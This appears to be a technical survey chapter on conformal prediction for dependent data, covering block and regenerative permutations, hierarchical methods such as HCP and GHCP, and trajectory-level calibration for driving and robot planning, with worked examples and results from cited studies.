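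For some series, no practical block length is enough. Zhai and colleagues study *long memory*, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. The share of cases covered can then fluctuate much more than usual, even over long stretches. In one case their theory includes, halving the fluctuations takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times as much for independent observations.

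*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) compares blocks of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 steps at 19 weather stations by their coverage on out-of-sample observations. This is a sensible way to explore the options, but a length chosen this way is likely to have better coverage on those observations than on new ones.

*DOMIC* (2026) presents a permutation test for changes in how two series depend on each other. On autocorrelated series with no such change, shuffling single time points gave a false alarm in 24.5% of runs, while shuffling blocks reduced the rate to 5% or less. In another simulation, the false-alarm rate was 6.5% with either of two fixed block lengths and 9.0% when the length was chosen from the data. The standard error was two percentage points, so the difference could be chance. Choosing the length on the training data avoids this possible source of extra false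 alarms.

### Thinning the recording

Thinning is simpler than permuting blocks. One keeps every K-th calibration score, discards the rest and applies ordinary split conformal prediction. (K is now the spacing between scores, not the number of blocks.)

Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, analyse this for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They recommend a spacing of about the *mixing time* multiplied by ln n, where n is the number of calibration scores and the mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started. For 36,000 frames and a mixing time of 50, that means keeping one frame in 525, which leaves 68 scores. Ignoring constants, their bound on the coverage error is about 12 percentage points without thinning and about 0.01 percentage points with it.

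Thinning brings average coverage closer to the level derived from the rank argument, because the remaining scores are almost independent. But it discards information, so the threshold from any one recording is less precise. In Zheng and Proutiere's bounds, the threshold's error grows by a factor of √(ln n), or about 3 in this example. A team with one recording and one threshold may care more about this loss of precision than about the improvement in average coverage.

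In their experiments on minute-by-minute exchange rates and hourly French electricity prices, coverage was close to the target with and without thinning. In simulations with little data, thinning gave too much coverage because of rounding. For example, with 14 scores left and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score and coverage averages 93.3%.

Zheng and Proutiere also analyse leaving a gap between training and calibration data that come from the same recording. The gap keeps near-copies of the last training frames out of the calibration set.

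One can also use every frame to set the threshold and use blocks only to estimate how precise the measured coverage is. To do this, one computes the share of frames covered in each calibration block and derives a standard error from how much these shares vary. Zhai and colleagues prove that this method works for large samples with short memory, if the blocks grow longer as the recording does while each becomes a vanishing share of it.

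Suppose an hour-long calibration recording is divided into 120 blocks of 30 seconds, the share of frames covered in each block has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the test recording also lasts an hour. The standard error of the test coverage is 2.6 points, so a result of 85% against a 90% target could easily be chance. Treating the frames as independent would give a standard error of 0.2 points, and the same result would seem to prove miscalibration.

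### Blocks that end when a state returns

A Markov chain can be cut into blocks that are exactly exchangeable. Suppose a recording lists the weather as clear (C), light rain (L) or heavy rain (H), and reads C L C H H C. Cutting before every C gives the blocks C L and C H H, followed by a final C. Swapping the two blocks gives C H H C L C. Both sequences start with C and contain the same transitions equally often, so any Markov chain produces them with the same probability. The data determine where the cuts fall, so the blocks differ in length.

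Persi Diaconis and David Freedman described this property, *partial exchangeability*, in 1980. *Extending Conformal Prediction to Hidden Markov Models with Exact Validity* (Nettasinghe, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) bases a prediction method on it. The method appends a candidate future to the recording, cuts the sequence wherever the candidate's final state occurs, and permutes the complete blocks. Anything before the first occurrence of that state stays in place. An arrangement scores high if the estimated chain gives a low probability to the states in its final positions. The p-value is computed as before, and the prediction set contains the true future with probability at least 1−α for a recording of any length, even though the transition probabilities are unknown.

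The method also works for *hidden Markov models*, in which a sensor gives only a noisy reading of each state. The sequence of state-reading pairs is a Markov chain, so one cuts wherever a pair recurs. This requires knowing the true states in the calibration recording. In simulations with three states, recordings of 60 to 180 steps and an 80% target, coverage for the next three states was within three percentage points of the target. With an accurate sensor and 180 steps, the prediction set contained about 15% of the 27 possible futures.

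This exact guarantee requires a short list of recurring states, and a video frame never recurs exactly. One could reduce each frame to a few categories, but the sequence of categories might not be a Markov chain, in which case the guarantee would not hold. The computation also grows quickly, since ten states over ten steps give ten billion candidate futures.

The number of blocks is random too. *Regenerative block empirical likelihood for Markov chains* (2011), which builds confidence intervals from such blocks, notes that the recording must be much longer than the average time between returns. If a state returns every 500 frames on average, an hour of video has only about 72 blocks.

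*Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the conflict histories of single countries. It examines an extreme case that is common in its data, a history with only one state. Suppose a country has always been at peace, and a candidate future ends in war. There is no earlier war at which to cut, so no permutation can change the history. Under the rule of Nettasinghe and colleagues, the p-value is 1, so the prediction set contains every future that ends in war. The set is valid but useless, as it is when there are too few blocks.

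### One drive is still one drive

Every method in this section assumes that future data will come from the same process as the recording. That is reasonable for the junction camera as long as conditions stay the same. In simulations by Stocker and colleagues, a sudden shift in the average after calibration reduced the block version's coverage to between 81% and 84%, no better than ordinary split conformal prediction.

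The assumption that blocks are exchangeable usually fails if the vehicle will make other drives. Blocks from one drive share a driver, camera and route, and often the weather. Dividing the drive into different blocks cannot show how much these factors vary between drives, because they do not vary in the data.

The effect can be large even with unlimited frames. Suppose each score is the sum of a drive effect and frame noise, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and one drive is long enough to determine its own 90% threshold exactly. That threshold covers an average of 77% of frames from another drive. For about 18% of pairs of drives, it covers fewer than half of the other drive's frames.

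A small estimated correlation between blocks does not rule out dependence, because an effect that stays constant throughout the drive does not show up in that estimate. If the next case comes from a new drive, the drive has to be the unit. With one calibration drive, the rank argument then supports a coverage claim of at most 50%.

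## Treating groups as units and predicting one member

A team with 5,000 frames from 100 recorded scenes, instead of one long drive, can easily get an exact guarantee by keeping one frame per scene, discarding the other 4,900 and applying ordinary split conformal prediction. Hierarchical methods avoid this waste by using every frame to set the threshold, but the guarantee depends on the number of scenes. The prediction target is one member of a new group, such as a frame from a 101st scene or a turn from a new conversation.

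### Four methods for grouped data

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed four such methods. They assume that each group has its own distribution, drawn at random from a population of distributions, and that the members of a group are independent draws from its distribution. If the model and the nonconformity score are already fixed, the methods differ only in how they turn the calibration scores into a threshold:

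- *Pooling distribution functions* means computing, for each possible threshold, the share of every group's scores at or below it, and averaging these shares over the groups. The method picks the smallest threshold at which the average reaches 1−α.
- *Double conformal* applies the split conformal rule twice, each time with an error rate of α/2. The first application gives every group its own threshold, and the second picks a high rank among these group thresholds.
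- *Subsampling once* draws one member at random from each group and applies ordinary split conformal prediction to these scores.
- *Repeated subsampling* does this many times. Each subsample gives a candidate outcome a p-value, the share of scores at least as high as its own, and the prediction set keeps every candidate whose average p-value is above α.

Subsampling once has the simplest justification. One random member from each old group and one random member from the new group form an exchangeable list, so coverage is at least 1−α. But the threshold depends on which members are drawn. Dunn and colleagues simulated one dataset with 100 groups of 100 members and recomputed a 90% interval 1,000 times. The upper end of the interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 with one subsample, but only from 2.4 to 2.7 when they averaged over 100 subsamples.

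Double conformal also guarantees 1−α, because the two errors of α/2 add up to at most α. The method is usually far too cautious. In another simulation by Dunn and colleagues, its coverage was close to 100% at a 90% target. With the scores used here, a 90% target also requires at least 19 groups of at least 19 members each.

The guarantees for the other two methods were weaker. Dunn and colleagues proved that pooling distribution functions reaches its target coverage as the number of groups grows, but they had no bound for a fixed number of groups. For repeated subsampling, they could guarantee only 1−2α coverage, because an average of valid p-values is in general valid only after doubling. For a 90% target, the guarantee was therefore 80%, although coverage in their simulations was close to 90%. They recommended pooling to users who accept a large-sample guarantee and repeated subsampling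 to everyone else.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Lee and colleagues found a single rule that explains why these two methods work so well. *Hierarchical conformal prediction*, or HCP, works as follows:

1. Split the data by whole groups. Train the model on some groups and keep K₁ groups for calibration.
2. Compute the score of every member of every calibration group.
3. Give each calibration group a total weight of 1/(K₁+1) and divide it equally among the group's members. A score in a group with N members then has weight 1/((K₁+1)N).
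4. Place the remaining weight, 1/(K₁+1), at infinity. It stands for the new group, whose scores are unknown.
5. Take as the threshold the smallest value at or below which the total weight is at least 1−α. The prediction set contains every outcome that scores at or below the threshold.

With 100 scenes of 50 frames, each frame has weight 1/5,050 and infinity has weight 50/5,050. At a 90% target, the threshold is the 4,545th smallest score, because 0.9 × 5,050 = 4,545. Pooling the frames as if they were exchangeable gives the 4,501st, so the exact guarantee requires a threshold 44 places higher in the ranking of 5,000 scores.

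The difference can be larger when scenes vary in length. Suppose the target is 80% and there are nine calibration scenes, eight with 10 frames and one with 50. Each scene has weight 0.1, as does infinity, so each frame has weight 0.01 in a short scene and 0.002 in the long one. If the long scene was recorded at night and all its errors are larger than those in the short scenes, the short scenes' weights add up to the required 0.8, so the threshold is the largest error in any short scene. The table compares this with pooling the 130 frames, and adds the opposite case, where the long scene has the smallest errors.

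| Long scene | HCP threshold | Threshold from pooled frames |
|---|---|---|
| Harder than the rest | Largest of the 80 short-scene errors | 25th smallest of the 50 long-scene errors |
| Easier than the rest | 70th smallest of the 80 short-scene errors | 55th smallest of the 80 short-scene errors |

In both cases the long scene pulls the pooled threshold strongly towards its own errors, whereas HCP counts it as one scene in nine. Whether a long scene should get more weight depends on how failures are counted under the safety requirement.

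### The guarantee and its proof

If the groups satisfy hierarchical exchangeability, HCP covers one member of a new group with probability at least 1−α. If scores from different groups never tie, this probability is also at most 1−α+2/(K₁+1). With 100 scenes and a 90% target, coverage is then between 90% and 92%. The group sizes must be exchangeable too, so the new group cannot come from a source that produces systematically larger or smaller groups.

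To begin the proof, suppose we can see all the scores in the new group. Let q be the weighted 1−α quantile of the scores in all K₁+1 groups, with equal weight on each group and no weight at infinity.

- Rearranging the members of a group does not change q. Since the members are exchangeable, the first member of the new group is as likely as any other to score at or below q. This probability therefore equals the expected share of the new group's members at or below q.
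- Swapping whole groups does not change q either. Since the groups are exchangeable, the expected share is the same for every group, so it equals the expected average share over all K₁+1 groups. By the definition of q, this average is at least 1−α.
- In reality, the new group's scores are unknown. Moving their weight to infinity can only raise the threshold, so coverage stays at or above 1−α.

For the upper bound, Lee and colleagues note that no single value has more weight than one group. The average share at or below q therefore exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(K₁+1). Moving the new group's weight to infinity adds at most another 1/(K₁+1).

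This proof also improves the guarantees for the two methods that Dunn and colleagues recommended. Repeated subsampling is HCP applied to a resampled copy of each group, so its guarantee rises from 1−2α to 1−α. With many subsamples, its threshold is practically the same as HCP's. Pooling distribution functions is HCP without the weight at infinity, and it guarantees coverage of at least 1−α−(1−α)/(K₁+1), which is 89.1% for 100 groups and a 90% target. Both results assume that group sizes are exchangeable, which the original, weaker results did not need.

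The result for pooling distribution functions also applies to the naive approach of ranking all 5,000 frames together, provided all the scenes are equally long. Pooling distribution functions then takes the 4,500th score and pooling the frames takes the 4,501st, so the naive approach also guarantees at least 89.1%. The argument about averaging over many independent scenes gives a worst-case figure of only about 73%. At a 99.9% target, however, the formula that gives 89.1% here guarantees only 98.9%.

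### Why 99.9% coverage needs 999 groups

The HCP threshold is finite only if the weight at infinity, 1/(K₁+1), is at most α, which means K₁ ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.1, nine groups are enough. For α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 groups, the same minimum as a rule that uses one score per scene. With 998 scenes, the threshold is infinite no matter how many frames they contain.

With exactly 999 groups, the finite scores have a total weight of 0.999, so for a 99.9% coverage target the threshold is the highest score of any frame in any scene. One badly labelled frame can then determine the size of every prediction set. *nuScenes* has 1,000 scenes, so using 999 for calibration would leave one for training the model. If its 84 driving logs are the groups instead, the highest target with a finite threshold is about 98.8%, even if all the logs are used for calibration.

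### Coverage and width in simulations

Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three of the earlier methods at an 80% target. They generated groups in which both the inputs and the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between members. They fitted a linear regression to half of the groups and used the other half for calibration. The table gives averages over 500 trials.

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width, 20 groups of 2 | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width, 100 groups of 5 |
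|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling distribution functions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| Subsampling once | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With 20 groups, only ten are left for calibration, and the weight at infinity makes a visible difference. HCP uses the 18th of the 20 calibration scores, while pooling distribution functions uses the 16th, so HCP's coverage is too high and pooling's is too low. With 50 calibration groups, the two methods' coverage differs by at most two percentage points.

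Subsampling once looks best on these averages. Its intervals are as narrow as those of HCP with 100 groups and narrower with 20, but its coverage varies more from one calibration set to the next. The study's standard errors imply that, with 100 groups, coverage in individual trials had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points for subsampling once and 3.1 for HCP. A team that calibrates only once would probably prefer HCP for its more consistent coverage, though this advantage shrinks as the members of a group become more alike.

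The double conformal results need some caution. Under the rule as Lee and colleagues write it, groups of two or five are too small for an 80% target, so all the intervals should be infinite. The widths are finite, which suggests that the simulation left out the correction at infinity.

### Frames in order and frames at random

Video frames are ordered, so they usually violate hierarchical exchangeability's requirement that members of a group be exchangeable. Suppose an object tracker drifts, so that its largest errors in each 50-frame scene always occur in the last five frames. A threshold that covers 90% of frames may then miss those five in every scene, so coverage for the last frame is zero.

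Randomly permuting the frames within each scene restores the assumption. If every scene, including the new one, gets its own random permutation that does not depend on the data, all orders of its frames are equally likely. The scenes must still be exchangeable with each other, but the frames within a scene can depend on each other in any way.

The permutation does not affect the HCP threshold, because the weights ignore frame order. It only changes the guarantee's target, which is now a frame picked at random from the whole new scene instead of the next frame the vehicle will see. An auditor who samples random moments from finished trips can use this guarantee directly, but it does not give a vehicle at frame 46 a reliable interval for frame 47.

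The guarantee can also be stated without reference to a random frame, as HCP covers at least a 1−α share of a new scene's frames in expectation. The second and third steps of the proof show this using only the exchangeability of whole scenes. The HCP threshold is the same as the one from conformal risk control if each scene counts as one case and the loss is the share of its frames that the method misses.

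If the guarantee has to hold at a particular position, one can calibrate on that position alone. For the eighth turn of a conversation, one uses the eighth turn of every calibration conversation that lasted that long. These turns are exchangeable with the eighth turn of a new conversation that also lasts that long, however successive turns depend on each other. Lin and colleagues studied this fixed-step guarantee for hospital patients. Each conversation contributes only one score, so the threshold is less stable, as it is with subsampling once.

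### Getting exchangeability from the sampling design

So far, exchangeability between groups has been an assumption about how the data arose. A team that chooses its own calibration data can instead make the groups exchangeable by sampling at random. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) develops this idea for surveys, where statisticians treat the population as a fixed list and the selection of the sample as the only source of randomness.

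Survey statisticians often use *cluster sampling*, in which they select groups, such as schools, and then people within each group. If both selections are simple random samples, the methods of Dunn and colleagues apply. For example, one can keep a single random member from each selected group. A test case drawn the same way, as a random member of a new random group, is then exchangeable with the members kept.

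For driving, this would mean drawing 500 trips at random from a fleet operator's complete register and labelling ten random frames from each. The guarantee for a random frame of another trip in the register would then hold without assumptions about traffic, weather or the dependence between frames. Wieczorek argues this for sampling with replacement and conjectures that it extends to sampling without replacement. Lee and colleagues' definition of hierarchical exchangeability includes this case, so HCP has its usual guarantee for an unsampled trip.

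This approach covers only the trips in the register, not next year's trips or those in another city. The two-step draw also differs from picking a frame uniformly from the whole register, unless all trips are equally long. Many real designs select some groups more often than others, for instance by oversampling trips with hard braking. Wieczorek has a weighted method for unequal selection of independent units, but leaves open the case of clusters selected with unequal probabilities.

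Wieczorek also recommends following the sampling design when splitting the data into training and calibration sets. For clustered data, this means putting each group entirely in one set, which also keeps the model from having an advantage on the calibration frames.

### Limiting how often misses fall in the same group

An average miss rate of 10% can mean that every frame fails in a tenth of scenes. Lee and colleagues propose a variant, HCP², that makes such concentrated failures less likely but doesn't guarantee coverage for every member at once. For each pair of members in a calibration group, it takes the smaller of their two scores. It then divides each group's weight equally among its pairs and sets the threshold to the weighted quantile at level 1−α² instead of 1−α.

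The smaller score of a pair exceeds the threshold only if both scores do. By the same proof as before, two random members of a new group are therefore both missed with probability at most α², which is 1% at α = 0.1. This guarantee rules out failure on every frame in a tenth of scenes, because the probability would then be at least 10%.

Lee and colleagues use HCP² for repeated measurements, where a group consists of several independent outcomes for one input. In this setting, HCP² bounds the average squared miss rate by α², so at most 1/c² of inputs, instead of 1/c, can have a miss rate above c times α. With α = 0.1, at most 4% of inputs can have a miss rate above 50%, compared with 20% under the ordinary guarantee.

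How much wider HCP²'s intervals must be than HCP's depends on how well the model identifies difficult cases. In a simulation with an 80% coverage target, some inputs had much noisier outcomes than others. When the score ignored this difference, HCP missed 20% of outcomes on average, while HCP² needed intervals so wide that it missed only 10%. When the score was scaled by an estimate of the local noise, both methods missed between 19% and 20%, so the stronger guarantee required almost no extra width.

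The results were similar for a chaotic system used as a simple weather model. Each group consisted of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. HCP² increased the average width only from 1.49 to 1.58 for a short horizon, but more than doubled it, from 10.4 to 22.0, for a horizon ten times as long.

Another obstacle is that a finite threshold now requires 1/α² − 1 groups, which is 99 for α = 0.1 but 9,999 for α = 0.01.

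### Using the first observations of a new group

HCP treats the new group as completely unknown, but some of its outcomes may already be available. For example, ten turns into a support conversation, the user may have confirmed which answers were correct. These turns alone are rarely enough for calibration, since even a 90% target needs nine calibration scores, so it would help to combine them with data from other conversations.

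This is straightforward if the size of the new group is known in advance. Suppose every scene has 40 frames and the first 10 of the new scene have labels. The 10 labelled frames receive their normal share of the scene's weight, and only the weight of the other 30 is placed at an infinite score. The HCP proof still holds under hierarchical exchangeability, because the threshold is again at least as high as it would be if all the scores were known.

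The final length of a conversation is usually unknown while it is going on. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this problem by borrowing a length from another group. Let o be the number of members already observed in the test group. Their method, GHCP, works like this:

1. Find the reference groups with more than o members. From these, one can choose a smaller pool whose sizes are closest to o.
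2. Pick one group from the pool at random as the *donor*. Give its size to the test group, and remove the donor from the calibration data.
3. Train a global model on the reference groups outside the pool. In each remaining group of the pool and in the test group, use the first half of o members to adapt the model, for example by mixing its prediction with their average outcome.
4. Score the other members. Each group, including the test group, has equal weight, divided among its scored positions. The weight of the test group's unseen positions goes to infinity.

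The test group must borrow its length from the donor because the number of turns seen so far is not comparable with the full length of a finished conversation. Otherwise, its size alone would distinguish it from the other groups, and the groups would not be exchangeable.

Suppose there are 20 reference groups of 21 members, ten of these groups form the pool, and 20 members of the test group are known. Ten of the known members are used to adapt the model and the other ten for calibration. After the donor is removed, nine calibration groups and the test group remain, each with weight 1/10. The only unseen position in the test group has weight 1/110, so 0.9% of the weight is at infinity. With ten calibration groups, HCP has 1/11 of the weight, or 9.1%, at infinity.

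GHCP guarantees coverage of at least 1−α under three assumptions:

- The groups' distributions are exchangeable, so nothing distinguishes the test group from the reference groups in advance.
- The sizes of the reference groups are exchangeable and independent of the groups' distributions.
- Given its distribution, the members of each group are independent draws from it.

The assumption about size is doubtful for conversations, which may last longer because the user keeps getting wrong answers. To test how much this matters, Mallick and colleagues simulated groups whose size was correlated with their average outcome. With a 90% target, the lowest coverage was 89.1% (standard error one percentage point), at a correlation of 0.75 and with 20 observed members. This is reassuring, but the simulation covers only one simple kind of dependence, in which group size affects the level of the outcomes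 but not how noisy they are.

### How much the first observations help

The main simulation used 20 reference groups of 21 members, and each group had a hidden effect that shifted all its outcomes. At a 95% target, HCP gave only infinite intervals, while GHCP gave finite intervals once it had 15 observations from the test group. At a 90% target, the average width of GHCP's intervals fell from 34.2 with no observations from the test group to 13.6 with 20. Coverage fell from 92.4% to 89.3%, which is within sampling error of the target. Most of the improvement in width came from adapting the model to the group, since the width at 20 observations was still 26.7 without this step.

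Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in full-time work, using 212 areas of California as groups. Each of 1,000 trials used 20 reference areas and one test area. At a 90% target, intervals averaged $531,277 wide for HCP and $174,906 wide for GHCP with 20 observations, which is 67% narrower.

This comparison overstates the benefit of GHCP, because HCP is unusually conservative with only ten calibration groups. The weight at infinity makes HCP use the 99% quantile of the observed scores, and its intervals covered 98.3% of incomes. Pooling distribution functions gave an average width of only $152,895 without using any data from the test area, although coverage was a little low at 88.2%. At an 80% target, where HCP is less conservative, GHCP reduced the width by 26%, which is probably a better estimate of how much the 20 observations narrow the intervals on these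 data.

Choosing the donor at random also means that two runs on the same data can give different intervals. Mallick and colleagues describe a version that averages over all possible donors. To keep its guarantee, this version has to use α/2 instead of α, which makes the intervals wider.

### What independence within a group means for turns

The third assumption of GHCP is stronger than exchangeability within a group. For a conversation, it means that the user, the topic and other lasting conditions fix a distribution of errors, and that each turn's error is drawn independently from it. Some conversations can be much harder than others, but once we know how hard a conversation is, an error in turn 7 must not help predict the error in turn 8.

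Real conversations often violate this assumption. If the model misunderstands a request in turn 3, it may keep giving wrong answers until the user notices in turn 9. Errors then come in runs, and the latest turn predicts the next one better than earlier turns do, which the assumption rules out. Questions can also get harder as a conversation goes on. Accuracy on early turns would then overstate the model's reliability on the next turn.

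A random permutation does not solve this problem. One can shuffle the finished reference conversations, but the observed turns of the current conversation are always its first ones, and the target is always the next. The income experiment could not show this problem because the order of people within each area had no meaning. Mallick and colleagues shuffled them, so the 20 "first" observations were a random sample of the area. Their simulations also drew the members of each group independently, so none of the experiments tested the method on ordered data.

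The assumption also lets GHCP work with few groups. In the example with 0.9% of the weight at infinity, GHCP gives a finite threshold for a 99% target from nine calibration groups, whereas HCP needs 99. Using so few groups is justified only if the earlier members of a group are a fair comparison for the next one. Otherwise, the threshold is finite even though there are too few groups to support it.

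Without this assumption, a team can still use earlier turns as part of the model's input. For example, it can include turns 1 to 7 in the input when making a prediction for turn 8, then calibrate on the eighth turns of other conversations. The coverage guarantee then requires only that the conversations are exchangeable.

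## Treating whole trajectories as units in driving and robotics

A car that plans its next few seconds needs predictions that hold at every step of the plan, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted region at any step may end up in the car's path. The natural unit is therefore the whole trajectory, the sequence of positions over the planning horizon. Each recorded trajectory gets one score and counts as one calibration case, and it is covered only if the predicted region contains the true position at every step.

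### Exchangeable time series

Lin and colleagues define time series as exchangeable if, for any choice of time steps, the values at those steps are exchangeable across series. If we pick steps 3, 7 and 20, for example, each pedestrian's path gives three positions, and reordering the pedestrians must not change the joint distribution of these triples. Under this definition, we can swap whole paths between pedestrians, but not time steps within a path.

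The steps within a series may therefore depend on each other in any way. Errors can grow with time or come in long runs, and there is no need to shuffle the frames or wait for dependence to fade. Even the tracker that drifts at the end of every scene is not a problem, because the calibration scores reflect the drift.

If we apply the same fixed rule to every trajectory and it returns one number for each, these numbers are exchangeable and the usual rank argument works. The meaning of the guarantee depends on what we choose the number to measure.

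### The largest error over the horizon

To cover all steps at once, the simplest choice is the largest error:

1. Train a model that predicts the next T positions.
2. For each of the n calibration trajectories, compute the distance between the predicted and the actual position at every step. The largest of these distances is the trajectory's score.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold C.
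4. Draw a circle of radius C around every predicted position of the new trajectory.

The largest error is at most C exactly when every error is at most C, so the true path stays inside all T circles with probability at least 1−α. With 200 trajectories and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st smallest score, since 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191. This rank is the same for 20 steps as for 2,000, but the scores are usually larger over a longer horizon.

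An older approach calibrates each of the T steps separately at an error rate of α/T, so the probability of a miss at one or more steps is at most α. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses it to plan a robot's path among pedestrians. With 200 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and α = 0.05, each step has an error rate of 0.25%, and its threshold is the score with rank ⌈201 × 0.9975⌉ = 201. Only 200 scores exist, so the threshold is infinite. For a finite threshold, the split rule needs at least T/α − 1 trajectories, or 399 here, while the largest-error rule needs 1/α − 1, or 19.

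Splitting α across steps makes the regions larger than necessary because errors along a trajectory tend to occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly, for example, stays away from the predicted path for several steps, so the misses fall in fewer trajectories than the permitted 5%. If the steps failed independently, splitting would waste little, since twenty steps with an error rate of 0.25% each would produce at least one miss in 4.9% of trajectories. The largest-error rule avoids the extra size because its scores already reflect how errors at different steps coincide.

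Lindemann and colleagues tested their regions on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, using 2,000 trajectories for calibration. At a 95% target over 20 steps, the regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%.

### Choosing a weight for each step

Prediction errors usually grow with time, so under the plain largest-error rule the last steps determine the score, and the circles around the first steps are larger than necessary because they match those around the last. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by multiplying the error at each step t by a weight w_t before taking the maximum. If C is the threshold for the weighted scores, the circle at step t has radius C/w_t.

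Suppose the typical error is 0.1 metres at the first of two steps and 1 metre at the second. With equal weights, both circles might need a radius of 1.6 metres. Weights of 10/11 and 1/11 put the two errors on the same scale. If the threshold is then 0.15, the radii are 0.165 and 1.65 metres, so the first circle's radius shrinks by about 90% and the second's grows by about 3%.

Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that add up to 1 and minimise C, the (1−α) quantile of the weighted scores. The exact optimisation program needs a yes-or-no variable for every step of every trajectory, which makes it slow for large problems. They prove that a simpler program without these variables reaches the same minimum, and solving it took 0.2 seconds on average in their pedestrian experiment. Because both programs minimise C rather than the average radius, the weights do not necessarily give the smallest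 regions overall.

The trajectories used to choose the weights cannot be reused to set the threshold, because the weights would fit them better than a new trajectory and the scores would no longer be exchangeable. In the pedestrian experiment, 50 of the 646 held-out trajectories were enough to choose the weights. In an experiment that predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller. But it left 600 for the threshold instead of 900, and the standard deviation of coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

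The table compares the two rules at a 95% target. Coverage is the share of trajectories with no miss at any step, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

| Experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues | Held-out trajectories | Steps | Coverage, α split across steps | Coverage, weighted largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians | 646 | 20 | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| F-16 altitude | 1,000 | 25 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

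The weighted rule also gave smaller regions in both experiments, and the reduction was larger for pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors. The split rule has to use a very high quantile at each step, and with long tails that quantile is far above the 95% quantile.

Rounding explains part of the split rule's excess coverage. With about 650 pedestrian trajectories and an error rate of 0.25% per step, the threshold at each step is the highest calibration score. The miss rates at the 20 steps then add up to at most about 3%, instead of the nominal 5%. Most of the remaining gap between 3% and the observed 0.5% probably comes from misses at different steps falling in the same trajectories.

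### Scoring the safety requirement directly

The score can be based on how well a trajectory meets a requirement instead of on a distance. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) predict, while a system is running, whether it will violate a requirement. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time that also defines the margin by which a trajectory meets a requirement. For example, if an aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, the margin is its lowest altitude over those steps minus 750 metres.

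The score of a calibration trajectory is its predicted margin minus its actual margin, so a high score means that the prediction was too optimistic. If the threshold is 60 metres, the monitor clears an aircraft only when its predicted margin is above 60 metres. At a 95% target, at most 5% of all trajectories will be cleared and still violate the requirement. The 5% is a share of all trajectories, not just the cleared ones, so if the monitor clears only a fifth of them, up to a quarter of those cleared could fail without breaking the guarantee.

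With 5,680 calibration trajectories for a simulated F-16, the threshold covered the score in 96 of 100 test trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues also tried the alternative of splitting α across the 200 steps. The rank at each step is then ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = 5,680, so even with this much data every threshold is the highest calibration score at its step, and the estimated margins were more pessimistic. The alternative's one advantage is that its separate regions show which part of a complicated requirement is at risk.

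Their second experiment simulated a car steering through a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 calibration trajectories for each of two controllers. They used only the method with one score per trajectory, because they had too little data for the other. For the requirement that the car stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre, the threshold covered the score in 95 of 100 test trajectories for both controllers, which was exactly the target. This close agreement is partly luck, because coverage with 200 independent calibration trajectories has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between calibration sets, and a test on 100 trajectories adds about two points of noise.

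### Splitting data by scenario

Some researchers keep trajectories whole when they split the data but not when they calibrate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, Fu and Chen (2026) predict which objects in a driving scene will become hazardous, and when. They generated about 1,000 scenarios in CARLA and split them at random 8:1:1 into training, calibration and test sets. No scenario is in more than one set, so the model has no advantage on the calibration frames.

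The calibration still treats smaller items as units. Fu and Chen compute a score for each object at each of eight future steps and set a separate threshold for each step and type of hazard. Several scores can come from the same scenario, so the exchangeability of scenarios is not enough to give the usual guarantee. Separate thresholds for each step also do not guarantee coverage of a hazard's whole duration, which is what their evaluation measures. The predictions included the full hazardous period for 85.1% of hazardous objects in scenarios with one hazard and 82.7% in scenarios with several.

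One could make the scenario the unit by taking the largest score over all its objects and steps. About 100 calibration scenarios would then support a target of up to roughly 99%. But the scenarios would have to be distinct. Fu and Chen create additional data by varying the traffic density in a scripted scenario. If these variants count as different scenarios, near-copies could still end up in different sets.

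### Few trajectories and large regions

As with other groups, the most obvious drawback of using trajectories as units is the number of recordings needed. In another CARLA experiment in their planning study, Lindemann and colleagues used 1,500 calibration trajectories of 30 seconds each. CARLA runs in real time, so collecting these took 12.5 hours of simulation.

The planner made decisions twice a second, or 60 times per run, but Lindemann and colleagues split α = 0.05 over only 30 steps because they considered their calibration data too limited for more. At 0.05/30 per step, the bound on the probability of an error anywhere in the 60 steps is 10%. The largest-error rule would have given a 95% guarantee for the full run with the same data.

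Having too few trajectories does not justify treating steps as the units, because a per-step guarantee barely limits how many trajectories contain a miss. A team can instead shorten the horizon, if the shorter horizon still serves its purpose, or collect more trajectories in simulation, if the simulator is realistic enough.

The other drawback is large regions. Some of the extra width is unavoidable, since being right at 20 steps is harder than being right at one. But regions can become so large that the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops moving. In the CARLA experiment, this made it impossible to plan the whole 30 seconds in advance.

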